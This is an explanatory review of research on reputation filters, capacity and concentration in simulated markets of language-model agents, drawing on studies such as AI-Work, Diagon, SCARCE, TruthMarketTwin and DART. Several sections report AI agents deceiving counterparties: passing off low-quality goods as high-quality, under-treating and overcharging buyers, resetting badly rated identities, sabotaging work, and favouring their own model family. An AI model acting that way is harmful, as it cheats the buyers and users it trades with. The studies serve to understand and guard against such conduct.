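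Work can also go to the first agent to respond in a market where buyers can compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), an open-source simulation from Microsoft, agents acting for customers choose among proposals from agents acting for services. Every model tested strongly favored the first proposal it received, so responding quickly gave an advantage 10 to 30 times as large as offering better quality did. A reputation threshold could help here, because it would remove the worst fast responders before the buyer's agent saw any proposals.

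### How AI-Work scores bids and matches jobs

Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar built a simulated freelance platform called AI-Work for *Strategic Self-Improvement for Competitive Agents in AI Labour Markets* (2025, revised for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026). In each round, an agent either bids on up to five jobs or trains one of its skills. Clients see an agent's price and its reputation for the skill the job requires, but not how skilled it is.

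In the standard version, each bid gets a score:

score = R^(1 − w) × (budget / bid)^w

R is the agent's reputation for that skill, from 0 to 1, and w is the weight on price, normally 0.4. An agent with a reputation of 0.9 that bids the full budget scores 0.94. An agent with a reputation of 0.6 scores 0.74 at the same price, and has to bid less than 54% of the budget to beat the first agent. If w is 0.1, the second agent has to bid less than 3%. AI-Work therefore has no reputation threshold, but a low weight on price has nearly the same effect as ranking agents by reputation.

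Reputation follows the Beta formula with two changes. Each new result halves the weight of all earlier ones, and an agent's starting score in a skill is the average of the market's five most recent results in that skill.

An agent can also raise its reputation without being hired, because the platform publishes a benchmark result whenever an agent trains. By default, an agent that bids but wins no job gets a free training step in the skill its preferred job required, and with it a new benchmark result. The ordinary agents in the ten-agent market could not raise their reputations this way, so AI-Work probably understates newcomer lockout in markets that rely on client ratings alone.

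The platform matches jobs to agents by deferred acceptance, a method that David Gale and Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1962 for college admissions:

1. Each job goes to the bidder with the highest score, after a small random adjustment.
2. An agent provisionally keeps the jobs it receives, up to its capacity.
3. If an agent is full and receives a job it prefers to one it holds, it gives up the job it likes least.
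4. Any job that an agent gives up or turns down goes to the next-highest bidder, until every job has an agent or has run out of bidders.

The result is stable, meaning that no client and agent would both rather have been matched with each other.

The capacity parameter is the number of jobs an agent can hold in one round. It is normally three. Suppose agent A has the highest score for two jobs. With a capacity of one, A keeps the job it prefers and the other goes to agent B. With a capacity of two, A does both and B may get nothing.

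AI-Work measures concentration. Every job takes one round, and if the best bidder for a job is at capacity, the job goes to another bidder in the same round. Some jobs go unfilled, but none waits in a queue, so AI-Work cannot measure delay.

### Skill variety, capacity and concentration

Chiu and colleagues first studied concentration with agents that act at random. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.70 when every job required the same skill to 0.24 when there were 64 skills. A reputation in one skill doesn't help an agent win jobs that require another, so more skills mean more separate contests. Since these agents didn't plan their bids, the concentration came from the market's rules and from luck. Language-model agents might spread out more if they look for skills with few rivals, or less if they all compete for the best-paid jobs.

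An appendix describes a separate test in which the researchers raised each agent's capacity from one job to eight. The Gini coefficient rose sharply when there were few skills, because the same highly rated agents could take more of the work. It rose much less when there were many skills. The appendix does not give figures for these increases.

The effect could be large. Suppose 50 agents compete for 16 jobs that all require the same skill, and the highest-rated agents always win. With a capacity of one job per agent, 16 agents get one job each, and the Gini coefficient for that round is 0.68. With a capacity of eight, two agents get all 16 jobs, and the coefficient is 0.96.

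Extra capacity can increase concentration while reducing delay, as it did in the ten-agent market when each trusted agent could do three tasks at once. The Gini coefficient therefore doesn't show whether tasks are late.

Chiu and colleagues also ran the market with eight language models and two fixed bidding strategies. Each run lasted 100 rounds, with four skills, up to 16 jobs a round and a capacity of three jobs per agent. Over ten runs, average shares of income ranged from 3.7% for Llama 4 Maverick to 15.0% for GPT-OSS-120B. These averages imply a Gini coefficient of only about 0.2, but income was probably more concentrated within individual runs, because different models did well in different runs. GPT-5's average share of 14.2%, for example, has a margin of error of nearly six percentage points.

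### When an average reputation misleads

A further experiment, in which all the language-model agents used GPT-5, shows how a filter could select the wrong agents if its score is badly chosen. One of the fixed strategies always bid on the jobs with the largest budgets, whatever skill they required. It had the highest average reputation of the five types of agent, at 3.36 stars out of 5, but the smallest market share, at 3.2%. The most successful type, whose prompt told it to assess its own skills, study its rivals and plan ahead, averaged 2.83 stars and had a 14.3% share.

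The averages cover all four skills, including ones an agent never offers. The successful type had 4.7 stars in its best skill, compared with 3.9 for the type that chased large budgets. Clients in AI-Work see only the rating for the skill they need, so they could tell the two types apart. A marketplace that filtered by the overall average would favor the wrong agents for specialized work.

Selecting by reputation can also improve the quality of the agents. Agents invested more in their skills when clients put little weight on price, and competed by bidding low when clients cared mostly about price. The successful type's bids averaged 93% of the budget at a price weight of 0.1 and 62% at a weight of 0.9. Better skills add to collective welfare, while lower bids only move money from agents to clients. A hard reputation threshold would probably encourage training less evenly, since an agent already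 well above the minimum gains nothing from improving further.

Paying for results is another way to encourage good work. Chiu and colleagues compared a flat fee with pay in proportion to performance, across ten versions of the market rules. Performance pay raised average client utility from 0.31 to 0.66, though some of that gain may be a transfer from agents to clients, because clients pay less for poor work. Agents also trained more often, in 23.7% of rounds on average instead of 19.3%, but this effect was smaller and less consistent.

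### Diagon: gains from trade and concentration of contracts

AI-Work mostly represents each agent's skill as a number. In *When Agent Markets Arrive* (Liu, Shang and Jin, 2026), agents do actual tasks, including programming, searching data and preparing documents. The paper's market, Diagon, has 25 agents from five model families, and each family has one agent specializing in each of five areas. Every agent both buys and sells work. In each round, it receives two tasks and has to hire other agents to do them.

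In Diagon, agents submit sealed bids, each with a price and a short proposal. The buyer sees the bidders' records and chooses a bidder. After inspecting the work, the buyer decides what share of the agreed price to pay, from 50% to 100%. Anything below 95% counts as a dispute. The percentage paid goes on the public records of both sides. These records inform choices, but Diagon has no reputation threshold that would block anyone.

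The April 2026 version compares this market with one in which agents do their own tasks:

| | Trading | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Average wealth per agent | $166.0 | $50.5 |
| Task success rate | 59.3% | 49.7% |
| Gini coefficient of wealth | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Gini coefficient of contracts | 0.39 | 0.28 |

The difference in wealth probably overstates the gain from trade. An agent working alone earned money in proportion to the quality of its results, which averaged 0.46 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the published profit formula, a buyer in the market receives a task's full value even if the work fails. This difference alone could roughly double the apparent gain. The July 2026 version reports a smaller advantage, with surplus per task 1.58 times as high with trade as without it. Both results compare trade with no trade, so neither isolates the effect of reputation.

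The versions also report opposite changes in concentration. In April, Liu and colleagues reported that trade became more concentrated over 24 rounds, with the Gini coefficient of trading volume rising from about 0.3 to 0.4. In the July version, trade became less concentrated. Diagon therefore doesn't support the idea that public records inevitably send more and more work to the same few agents.

Diagon measures concentration but not delay. Each agent starts a separate temporary worker for every contract it wins, and the market's rules don't limit the number of contracts. A task that attracts no acceptable bid is offered again with a 15% higher reward, so the reward doubles after about five failed rounds. The number of failed rounds would measure delay, but the published results don't include it.

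### Disputes and the accuracy of records

About 42% of transactions in the April version ended in a dispute, mostly because the work was bad. But buyers also underpaid for 14% of adequate work. The published totals imply that they also paid in full, or nearly in full, for about a sixth of inadequate work.

These errors would cause a filter to exclude some reliable agents. If the trusted agents in the ten-agent market, which succeed 95% of the time, faced buyers like Diagon's, only about 83% of their tasks would end without a dispute. With 100 tasks on record, about three in ten such agents would fall below a threshold of 0.8 at any given time, purely because of unfair disputes and bad luck. The threshold would keep out nearly all the ordinary agents, but it would also cut the market's trusted capacity from three agents to about two.

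An agent's record also depends on who hires it. Buyers running on GLM, a model family from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, disputed 16.7% of adequate work, while those running on GPT disputed 2.0%. Two equally good sellers could therefore fall on different sides of a threshold because they had different customers. Telling agents to be honest increased disputes, an effect Liu and colleagues attribute to more candid judgments of poor work.

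### Stricter selection and visible model identity

The "fierce selection" test in the April version speeds up the replacement of poor agents rather than making the reputation filter stricter. Normally, every six rounds the poorest agent leaves and the richest produces a successor with the same model and skills but no reputation. Under fierce selection, three agents leave every three rounds. Liu and colleagues describe this as tripling the pressure, but the stated settings imply six times as many replacements, or about 24 over 24 rounds in a market of 25 agents.

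When Liu and colleagues replaced agents frequently, every outcome they tested got worse. Frequent replacement keeps filling the market with agents that have no record, so buyers know less about whom they are hiring. It may also reduce the variety of models and skills. The result suggests that wiping out reputations too often is harmful, but it doesn't show what would happen if the same agents stayed and buyers required a higher minimum score. Liu and colleagues ran the test only once.

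In another single-run test, trade between model families fell from 86% to 67% of the total when agents could see which family each trading partner belonged to. Of each agent's 24 possible partners, 20 were from other families, so choosing at random would have given 83%, close to the share when family was hidden. Agents therefore favored their own family only when they could see it.

Buyers' preference for their own family works like a filter based on something other than past performance. Each area of skill has five specialists, one from each family. A buyer that insisted on its own family would have only one specialist for each task, and if that agent were busy, the buyer would have to wait or accept a less suitable one. In Diagon the main harm is probably poorer matches between tasks and skills rather than delays, since agents can start as many workers as they need.

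### Copying a trusted agent

The best argument that reputation filters are harmless in markets of AI agents may be that, if owners can copy a trusted agent whenever demand rises, a filter may send it all the work without making anyone wait. Diagon's temporary workers illustrate this. Buyers would also get an agent of known quality instead of trying an unknown one.

Chiu and colleagues expect copying to favor monopoly, much as the low cost of copying software has let a few companies dominate many software markets. They suggest giving agents with lower reputations a better chance of being matched, so that they can still compete and improve. This concern about concentration and its longer-term effects is compatible with the claim that copying can prevent delay.

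That claim is probably right for many tasks. Translating a page or summarizing a report requires little more than calls to a language model, and an owner with a large enough account can run many such jobs at once. Four kinds of limit make the claim less certain for other work.

Computing time is the most basic limit on copying a trusted agent. A copy of an ordinary program costs almost nothing to run, but a language-model agent uses more computing time on every job. Ten copies of one agent may use no more than ten different agents would, so the limit matters when the trusted agent's owner can't get more computing time quickly and other owners have some to spare.

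An owner with little cash also can't accept unlimited work, even if every job is profitable, because under escrow an agent pays for computing before it receives any money. Overhead can also make some jobs unprofitable. Diagon normally multiplies the reward and execution cost of each task by ten, to represent a bundle of similar work. Without that multiplier, the cost of deciding whom to hire and what to bid exceeded the gains, and agents went bankrupt.

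Companies that sell access to language models also commonly limit how many requests or words an account can process per minute. Copies that use the same account share that limit. If an account allows 100 requests a minute and each copy makes 20, five copies can run at full speed, and a sixth slows the others down. The owner can ask for a higher limit or use another provider, but perhaps not before the deadline. Neither AI-Work nor Diagon tests how often this happens.

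The last limit is access to shared tools, such as a customer's database or a machine for running tests. A hundred copies of an agent can't finish sooner than one if they all have to wait for the same machine.

### Agents queuing for one machine

*SCARCE* (Kumar, Abebe and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of shortage with five coding agents that work on separate projects but share one sandbox, an isolated computer environment where only one agent can run commands at a time. Each agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and an executable file that the agent can run but not decompile. Without time in the sandbox, an agent can't examine the original program or test its own version.

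In the basic setting, each agent has 25 minutes per project and 1,000 credits to bid for sandbox time. Agents state the queue position and length of time they want, explain their request, and may send one another private messages. They then vote on the order. Negotiating doesn't use an agent's 25 minutes, but waiting for the sandbox does. If all five agents are always running or waiting, each gets an average of five minutes in the sandbox. Adding five copies would cut that to two and a half.

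Although the agents had instructions to decide mainly by price, those running on the newest models also developed their own rules. Claude Opus 5 agents gave priority to shorter jobs in 44% of negotiating rounds and showed concern for their reputation in 30%. Some agents took turns under standing agreements or gave up a good position to keep an earlier promise. In a few rounds, allies favored each other over an outsider with a similar request. GLM-5.3 agents formed coalitions in 27% of rounds when they could remember earlier rounds, and in none when they couldn't.

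These informal reputations could affect a marketplace's public scores. An agent left out of a coalition may get its sandbox time later and miss its deadline. Buyers would then give it a lower rating, even though its work was as good as its rivals'. Yu's simulated workers, by contrast, lost their ratings because too many buyers chose them.

Kumar and colleagues also compared GLM-5.3 agents that were close to their deadlines with those that had more time. Each run covered four projects in a row.

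| Project | Average bid when the deadline was close | Average bid with more time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 101 | 46 |
| Second | 131 | 39 |
| Third | 70 | 225 |
| Fourth | 219 | 236 |

Agents under pressure bid much more than the others on the first two projects, but less on the last two. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the agents had become better at judging when they could no longer finish, and so stopped competing for time they couldn't use. That could reduce lateness overall, just as dropping hopeless tasks allowed the filtered ten-agent market to recover. However, an agent that gives up too early abandons a task it could have completed.

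Money gave only a temporary advantage. A GLM-5.3 agent started with 1,500 credits, while the others started with 1,000. It got first place in the queue in 45% of its rounds when it had more than two-thirds of its budget left, but in 11% when it had less than a third.

The study measures how agents negotiate and how often they get first place, but not how the completed work is distributed or how many projects are late. Kumar and colleagues say they haven't established whether the informal rules help or harm the group, and propose comparing these rules with a central scheduler. SCARCE demonstrates a bottleneck that copying can't remove, but doesn't show how much delay it causes.

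Limits on copying cause a reputation filter to reduce output only when the agents it excludes have resources that the trusted ones can't use. Suppose all ten agents in the earlier example depend on one machine that can handle three tasks an hour. First-come-first-served then produces 3 × 0.845, or about 2.5, good results an hour, and the filter produces 2.85, because the excluded agents would have added no machine time. But if each owner has a separate account that can run only one task at a time, the filter leaves seven accounts idle and reduces output as before.

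## Markets of AI sellers with and without reputation

A market that drops its reputation filter regains the capacity of the agents it excluded, along with their failures. In the ten-agent market, ordinary agents failed 20% of the time under every set of rules, but real sellers may do worse work if cheating has no consequences. Several research groups have tested this with language-model agents. Their simulations have no queues or deadlines, so they measure how reputation improves honesty and quality but not how much delay a filter causes.

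### Experts whose work buyers can't judge

*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) simulates a market for services in which the seller knows what the buyer needs and the buyer doesn't. Car repair is the usual example. Four expert agents sell to four buyer agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-5.1. In each round, every buyer has either a big or a small problem, with equal probability. A thorough fix costs the expert $6 and solves both kinds. A cheap fix costs $2 and solves only small problems. A solved problem is worth $10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stays out of the market gets $1.60.

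Experts post a price for each fix and can then cheat in three ways. Under-treatment means doing the cheap fix on a big problem, so the buyer pays but the problem remains. Overcharging means doing the cheap fix and billing for the thorough one. Over-treatment means doing the thorough fix when the cheap one would have been enough. Overcharging only moves money from buyer to seller, but the other two reduce collective welfare.

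An expert that always does the cheap fix and bills $5 makes $3 on each sale. Its buyers gain $5 when their problem is small and lose $5 when it is big, so on average they gain nothing and would be better off staying out of the market.

Erlei and Meub ran 15 markets of 16 rounds under each set of rules. In some markets, buyers could recognize each seller from one round to the next, while in others the sellers' labels and positions changed every round. "Reputation" here means a buyer's own memory of its past dealings with a seller, and the market has no public score or filter.

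The effect of making sellers identifiable depended on the experts' instructions. When Erlei and Meub told experts to care only about their own payoff, making sellers identifiable significantly lowered total income, and buyers bore the loss. When they gave experts no objective, it significantly raised total income. The last row of the table is calculated from the published averages.

| | Self-interested, anonymous | Self-interested, identifiable | No objective, anonymous | No objective, identifiable |
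|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total income per round | $15.23 | $9.75 | $14.60 | $20.18 |
| Buyers' income over 16 rounds | $160 | $55 | $103 | $184 |
| Buyers who bought, per round | 67% | 78% | 77% | 88% |
| Average price paid | $3.95 | $4.11 | $4.66 | $4.63 |
| Big problems under-treated | 100% | 100% | almost 100% | 87% |
| Purchases that solved the problem | 69% | 48% | 63% | 77% |

Queues can't explain the loss in the self-interested case, because an expert can serve all four buyers at once. Prices don't explain it, because the average price was only 16 cents higher with identifiable sellers, and a price just moves money between buyers and sellers. Participation doesn't explain it either, because more buyers took part, which should have raised total income.

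The share of purchases that solved the buyer's problem fell from 69% in the anonymous markets to 48% in the identifiable ones. Self-interested experts always did the cheap fix on big problems, whether or not buyers could recognize the expert, so a purchase worked only if the problem was small. The design called for about half the problems to be small, so about half of purchases should have worked. The 48% fits this, but the 69% is too high to be ordinary luck over some 640 purchases. The anonymous markets apparently had more small problems than the design called for, which is unrelated to reputation.

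If exactly half the problems had been small in every market, the same behavior would have produced about $10.1 a round with anonymous self-interested experts and $10.8 with identifiable ones. With experts who had no objective, it would have produced about $10.7 and $12.7. By this estimate, the harm from reputation disappears and the benefit shrinks to about a third of its published size.

The experiment gives better evidence that being recognizable didn't make self-interested sellers honest. Buyers chose mainly by price and kept returning to sellers who had cheated them. In the identifiable markets, they earned $55 over 16 rounds but would have had $102 if they had never bought anything. Reputation can't discipline sellers if buyers ignore it, so a marketplace with buyers like these would lose little honesty by hiding sellers' identities. A filter applied by the platform might do more to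 keep sellers honest, because it wouldn't depend on each buyer's judgment.

Other rules had larger or more consistent effects. When buyers could verify which fix they had received and experts had to charge the matching price, making sellers identifiable raised total income over 16 rounds from $158 to $201 in the self-interested case and from $129 to $242 with no objective. In separate one-round markets, buyers usually stayed out unless a rule obliged experts to solve the problem, in which case every buyer entered. Instructing experts to care about fairness or about the total payoff nearly eliminated under-treatment, but an open marketplace can't dictate the instructions that owners give their agents. Experts told to maximize the total payoff also priced so low that they lost money.

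Work was still concentrated when reputation was removed. In the anonymous markets with no objective, about three of the four buyers bought in a typical round, nearly always from the same seller, because they all chose the cheapest. In a human experiment with the same design, each active seller had about 1.5 buyers.

If each expert could serve only one buyer a round, about two of the three buyers would have had to wait. The same crowding can therefore occur without a reputation filter, when buyers choose sellers by price instead of rating.

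### Cooperation among agents that choose their partners

Reputation has a much larger effect when agents use it to decide whom to deal with. Ren, Fu and colleagues (2026) built such a system, RepuNet, in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. After each meeting, an agent writes a short assessment of its partner, scores it from −1 to 1, and decides whether to keep it as a contact. The agent also assesses its own standing and can pass on gossip, which other agents use to update their views.

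Ren and colleagues tested the system with 20 agents running on GPT-4o mini, some inclined to help the group and others to help themselves. They ran each of three scenarios five times. The first was the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. In the second, agents decide whether to join a voluntary energy-saving program. In the third, which is the closest to a marketplace, an investor gives money to another agent that promises a share of the proceeds. The money doubles, and the other agent then keeps or breaks its promise.

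The table gives the rates of cooperation at the end of the runs.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93% | 85% | 98% |
| Reputations without gossip | 90% | 81% | 96% |
| Gossip without reputations | 46% | 29% | 26% |
| Neither | 9% | 19% | 17% |

If partners in the prisoner's dilemma chose independently of each other, each agent would average 2.9 points per meeting at a cooperation rate of 93% and 1.3 points at a rate of 9%. A market that removed all memory of past conduct could therefore lose more than half the value of each exchange, if its agents were as tempted to cheat as these were.

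Dropping a minimum score is a much smaller change than that, since buyers would still see the ratings and could choose to avoid known cheats. RepuNet has no fixed threshold either. Its agents also had to reflect on how others saw them, which may have encouraged cooperation apart from any fear of losing partners. The experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

Agents with low reputations became isolated. Isolating them is useful when they cheat, as most of them did here, but it wastes capacity when they are honest and merely less accurate. Ren and colleagues measured how often agents cooperated when they met, so their results wouldn't show a shortage of willing partners.

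### A public score compared with other safeguards

A public score added nothing measurable in a marketplace where agents already remembered their partners. In *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, Ng and Shen (2026) simulated 18 traders running on the model DeepSeek-V3, each instructed to maximize its own utility. Each agent can produce only one of three goods, losing 1 point of utility per unit produced and gaining 3 per unit consumed of the other two, so it has to barter with its seven to nine neighbors in the trading network. An agent can accept an offer, reject it, or take the goods and deliver nothing.

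Ng and Shen ran the market once under each of eight sets of rules, for 200 rounds each time. They added four programmed cheats after round 50, four more after round 100 and eight more after round 150. The table shows the utility of honest agents under five of these sets of rules.

| Rule | Rounds 1–50 (no added cheats) | Rounds 151–200 (16 cheats) | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 407 | 1,556 |
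| Network rewiring | 339 | 336 | 1,352 |
| Communication only | 318 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts with penalties | 271 | 287 | 1,130 |
| Public reputation score | 283 | 256 | 1,105 |

The market with a public score did 9% worse than the one with communication only. The communication-only market still had a form of reputation, since its agents could see every past partner's record of cooperation and could warn others publicly. The comparison therefore tests whether a public score improves on private memory and word of mouth.

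The score also had a design flaw. Every agent started at a perfect 1, and each trade moved its score a tenth of the way toward 1 after a success or toward 0 after a defection, so it took seven defections for a newly added cheat's score to fall below 0.5. This flaw can't be the whole explanation, because the market with the score was already 11% behind before any cheats arrived.

The 9% gap may be chance. Ng and Shen later replaced the programmed cheats in the mediation market with language-model saboteurs, and the first version of these saboteurs raised honest agents' utility by 14%. They suggest that the saboteurs added useful trade. Whether or not they are right, one run per rule can't establish that the score caused the 9% gap.

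Network rewiring, which used public scores and let agents drop a neighbor and ask for a new one, did 12% better than communication alone. Like RepuNet, this result suggests that reputation is most useful when agents can change partners based on it.

Mediation did best by making cheating impossible. If both sides handed a trade to a neutral program, it carried out the exchange under rules the agents had voted for. They used it for 58% of trades. Agents made about 8,300 trades in the mediation market, a third fewer than the 12,600 under communication only, but honest agents gained 29% more. Contracts, which punished breaches afterward, led to only 2,700 trades. Many agents refused to sign, and about a fifth of the contracts that came due were breached.

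A market that removes its reputation filter could therefore replace part of it with a guaranteed exchange, similar to escrow. But the goods in this simulation don't vary in quality, and a mediator can ensure that a seller delivers a report before getting paid, but not that the report is correct.

### Ratings with no consequences, and refundable stakes

In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied sellers who can lie about quality. In their simulation, TruthMarketTwin, ten sellers and ten buyers running on GPT-4o trade for ten rounds at prices the platform fixes.

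| | Cost to seller | Price | Value to buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | $4 | $8 | $12 |
| Low quality | $2 | $3 | $4 |

An honest high-quality sale earns each side $4. A seller that passes off a low-quality product as high-quality earns $6, and the buyer loses $4. Buyers discover the true quality only after paying, and then rate the seller up or down.

Lei and colleagues compared a market that had only these ratings with one that also offered a refundable guarantee. In the second market, a seller could stake $8 on a claim of high quality. A buyer could challenge the claim for $1 and received the stake if the claim was false. A successful challenge turns the liar's $6 profit into a $2 loss. An honest seller makes $4, so lying about a guaranteed product earns less on average than honesty once buyers challenge more than a quarter of false claims.

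Each market ran five times, with these average results per run:

| | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Counterfeit sales | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality products | 216 | 365 |
| Sellers' profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Buyers' gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Guarantees reduced counterfeits from 13% of sales to 3% and raised the combined gains of buyers and sellers by 55%. Almost all of that increase came from about 149 additional genuine high-quality products per run. Buyers in both markets bought everything on offer, so sales must have risen because sellers produced more, although Lei and colleagues suggest that the cause was buyers' greater trust in guaranteed products. The published quantities imply that sellers spent about 64% of their production budgets in the ratings-only market and 92% with guarantees. Unlike a reputation filter, the guarantee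 improved quality without reducing output.

In interviews, sellers also showed that they understood how to exploit ratings. When asked what they would do if the market were about to close, all of them said they would switch to low quality. In 63% of interviews, sellers said they would abandon a badly rated identity and start again under a new one, and they did so about 11 times per run. The questions were hypothetical and spelled out the dishonest option, so the answers probably overstate what sellers would have planned unprompted.

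A bad rating never lost a seller a sale in this market, because buyers had far more money than they needed to buy the entire supply, and they bought all of it. The design resembles a marketplace that has removed its filter but still displays ratings, which buyers ignore. A minimum rating would have left some sellers with unsold products, but Lei and colleagues didn't test whether that would have deterred lying as well as the guarantee did.

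The amount of cheating also varied widely with the setting. Lei and colleagues put messages about financial pressure into the sellers' chat, expecting more deception, but ratings-only markets had fewer than 10 counterfeit sales per run in all three pressure scenarios, compared with 45.8 in the main test. Guarantees cut the number to 1 or less in two of those scenarios. In the third, which announced a price war, they reduced it only from 9.8 to 8.0.

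A guarantee needs a reliable way to check quality. In TruthMarketTwin, the buyer always learns the truth and challenges are always decided correctly. In the Diagon market, buyers disputed 14% of adequate work. If a marketplace upheld disputes against that share of adequate work, an honest seller in TruthMarketTwin would lose an average of $1.12 per guaranteed high-quality sale, more than a quarter of its profit. For tasks that are easy to check, though, a guarantee could replace much of a filter's function, and a stake, unlike a rating, doesn't require a work history.

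### When the fastest seller wins

First-come-first-served also has a selection bias, toward agents that respond quickly. This did no harm in the ten-agent market, where every agent was equally likely to claim a task. If each ordinary agent claimed tasks at twice the rate of a trusted one, perhaps because it ran on a smaller and faster model, the success rate would fall from 84.5% to 82.6%, and the failure cost at which the filter breaks even would fall from 2.85 to about 2.4 times the value of a success. If ordinary agents succeeded only half the time, the same difference in speed would lower the success rate from 63.5% to 57.9%.

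The preference for first proposals in *Magentic Marketplace* creates the same bias. In this simulation, customers' agents look for restaurants or building contractors that meet a request, and can question the businesses' agents before accepting a proposal. The main experiments had up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, with five runs per condition. The models included GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, two versions of Claude Sonnet and several smaller open models.

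Customers' agents accepted the first proposal they received 60% to 100% of the time, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely accepted the third. The 10- to 30-fold advantage for speed compares how often early and late proposals won. It doesn't measure how much quality an agent would give up for a faster reply. Even in the least biased result, GPT-4.1 accepted the first contractor's proposal 60% of the time and the third's 13.3%, a 4.5-fold advantage.

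The order of businesses in the search results mattered much less. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the list. The bias toward early offers apparently arose because agents took the first acceptable offer without waiting for others. A marketplace might therefore reduce the bias by holding proposals for a few seconds and delivering them together, a delay that would matter little for a task due in three hours.

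A bias toward speed gives sellers a reason to spend on faster replies instead of better work. It also weakens the argument that buyers can protect themselves once a filter is gone, because displayed ratings don't help if the buyer's agent accepts an offer before a better-rated seller replies. A minimum score would still keep out low-rated sellers in that case.

A filter could also help buyers' agents by giving them fewer options. In *Magentic Marketplace*, increasing the number of search results from 3 to 100 lowered customers' total gains by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw, and longer lists seem to have led them to worse ones. But the experiment shortened the list by relevance to the request, and a list shortened by reputation might leave out the businesses that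 fit best.

These models are now more than a year old, but later work still treats order effects as a serious problem. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026), an audit of AI shopping agents, found a strong bias toward options that came first. *PriceBench* (2026), which tests how booking agents weigh price, quality and brand, measures a model's preferences only after confirming that order doesn't determine its choices.

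Training may reduce a related habit, pursuing one trading partner without testing the others. In one example from *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026), a seller's agent that had not been trained received three similar opening bids, pursued only the slightly higher bidder, and captured 1.5% of the available surplus. In another example, after reinforcement learning, the agent quoted its list price to all three buyers, watched which of them raised their bids, and captured 84.7%. A buyer's agent that learned to compare sellers this way would make an unfiltered market safer, but it would also be more likely to pick the same highly rated sellers as every other buyer's agent.

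## Allocation rules that combine reputation with workload

Reputation filters reduce output when they leave usable agents idle or overload the best ones. A rule that weighs each agent's reputation against its workload could avoid both problems, as Han Yu's SWORD did for simulated crowd workers. Researchers have since built similar rules for language-model agents, the most detailed of which is in *DART* (Kumal, Liu and Xu, 2026). In DART, a central program called the orchestrator splits a user's request into subtasks, identifies which depend on others, and assigns each to an agent. This makes DART closer to a platform that assigns work than to an open market where buyers choose. A blockchain stores the agents' reputations and deposits.

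### How DART assigns a task

DART uses three variables for each agent. One of them, capability, is a list of the agent's strengths in ten skills, such as planning and understanding instructions. The orchestrator uses cosine similarity to compare this list with the task's requirements, which gives a match M between 0 and 1. Cosine similarity compares proportions, so if a task requires two skills, an agent that is mediocre at both matches as well as one that excels at both.

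Reputation, ρ, also runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. After each task, DART moves it partway toward a performance score that rises with success, quality and passed checks, and falls with lateness. Past failures and recent suspicious behavior lower it further. Workload, L, is the total complexity of the agent's current subtasks divided by its capacity.

The orchestrator combines the three into a suitability score:

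suitability = λ₁M + λ₂ρM − λ₃L

The weights λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ add up to 1. In Kumal and colleagues' overview, the agent with the highest suitability gets the task. In their detailed algorithm, the orchestrator instead draws an agent at random, with each agent's chance proportional to e^suitability.

The two versions would behave very differently. Suitability can vary by at most 1 between agents, so under the random draw the best possible agent is at most e (about 2.7) times as likely to get a task as the worst possible one. In the ten-agent market, with equal weights and every agent idle and well matched, the three trusted agents would get 31% of the tasks, hardly more than the 30% they get by chance. An agent at full capacity would still be 72% as likely to get a task as an equally good idle one. Some tasks would wait for busy agents while other agents sat idle, which never happens under first-come-first-served.

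If the agent with the highest score gets the task instead, an idle ordinary agent, with a score of 0.60, is chosen over a fully occupied trusted one, with 0.31. DART would then give each task to the best available agent, which is one of the better rules for that market.

### What the DART tests measured

Kumal and colleagues tested the random draw with 19 agents and 150 tasks, such as querying databases and running operating-system commands. They ran each configuration five times, and the margins are standard deviations across those runs.

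| Information used | Success rate | Retries per task |
|---|---|---|
| Capability only | 89.07% ± 2.14 | 0.35 |
| Capability and reputation | 90.40% ± 1.92 | 0.31 |
| Capability, reputation and workload | 90.93% ± 3.08 | 0.30 |
| Full system | 93.33% ± 2.26 | 0.23 |

Over the 750 tasks in five runs, adding reputation to capability produced ten more successes, and adding workload produced another four. Either gain could easily be due to chance. The full system had 32 more successes than capability alone, which is less likely to be chance, but more than half of that gain appeared when the full system added rewards, penalties and detection of suspicious behavior.

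The test was also unlikely to show any effect of workload. Each run had 150 consecutive rounds, and each round took one task from arrival to final scoring. If every task finished before the next one arrived, no agent could build up a queue.

Kumal and colleagues didn't compare DART with first-come-first-served. Their formulas for reputation and pay include deadlines, but they didn't report the share of tasks finished on time or a measure of concentration. They reported an "allocation delay", which fell from 1.17 seconds with capability alone to 1.12 in the full system. But in all six configurations tested, this figure equals one plus half the number of retries per task, so it was apparently calculated from the retries and isn't separate evidence about waiting.

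DART also permanently excludes agents whose recent behavior looks suspicious enough. When three agents began sabotaging their work, the system removed them after 2, 11 and 20 rounds and kept all the honest agents. In a separate simulation with a stricter exclusion threshold of 0.35, detection took 7.3 rounds on average, but the false-quarantine rate, which measures mistaken exclusions, was 13.2%. With thresholds of 0.55 and above, there were no mistaken exclusions, but detection took up to 15.7 rounds.

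### An earlier allocator and a router that learns

*Towards Transparent and Incentive-Compatible Collaboration in Decentralized LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Qi, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar rule in which smart contracts assign the work. An agent's score rises with its capability and reputation and falls with the number of tasks it already has. The simulation ran 20 GPT-4 agents for 50 rounds, with five new tasks in each round.

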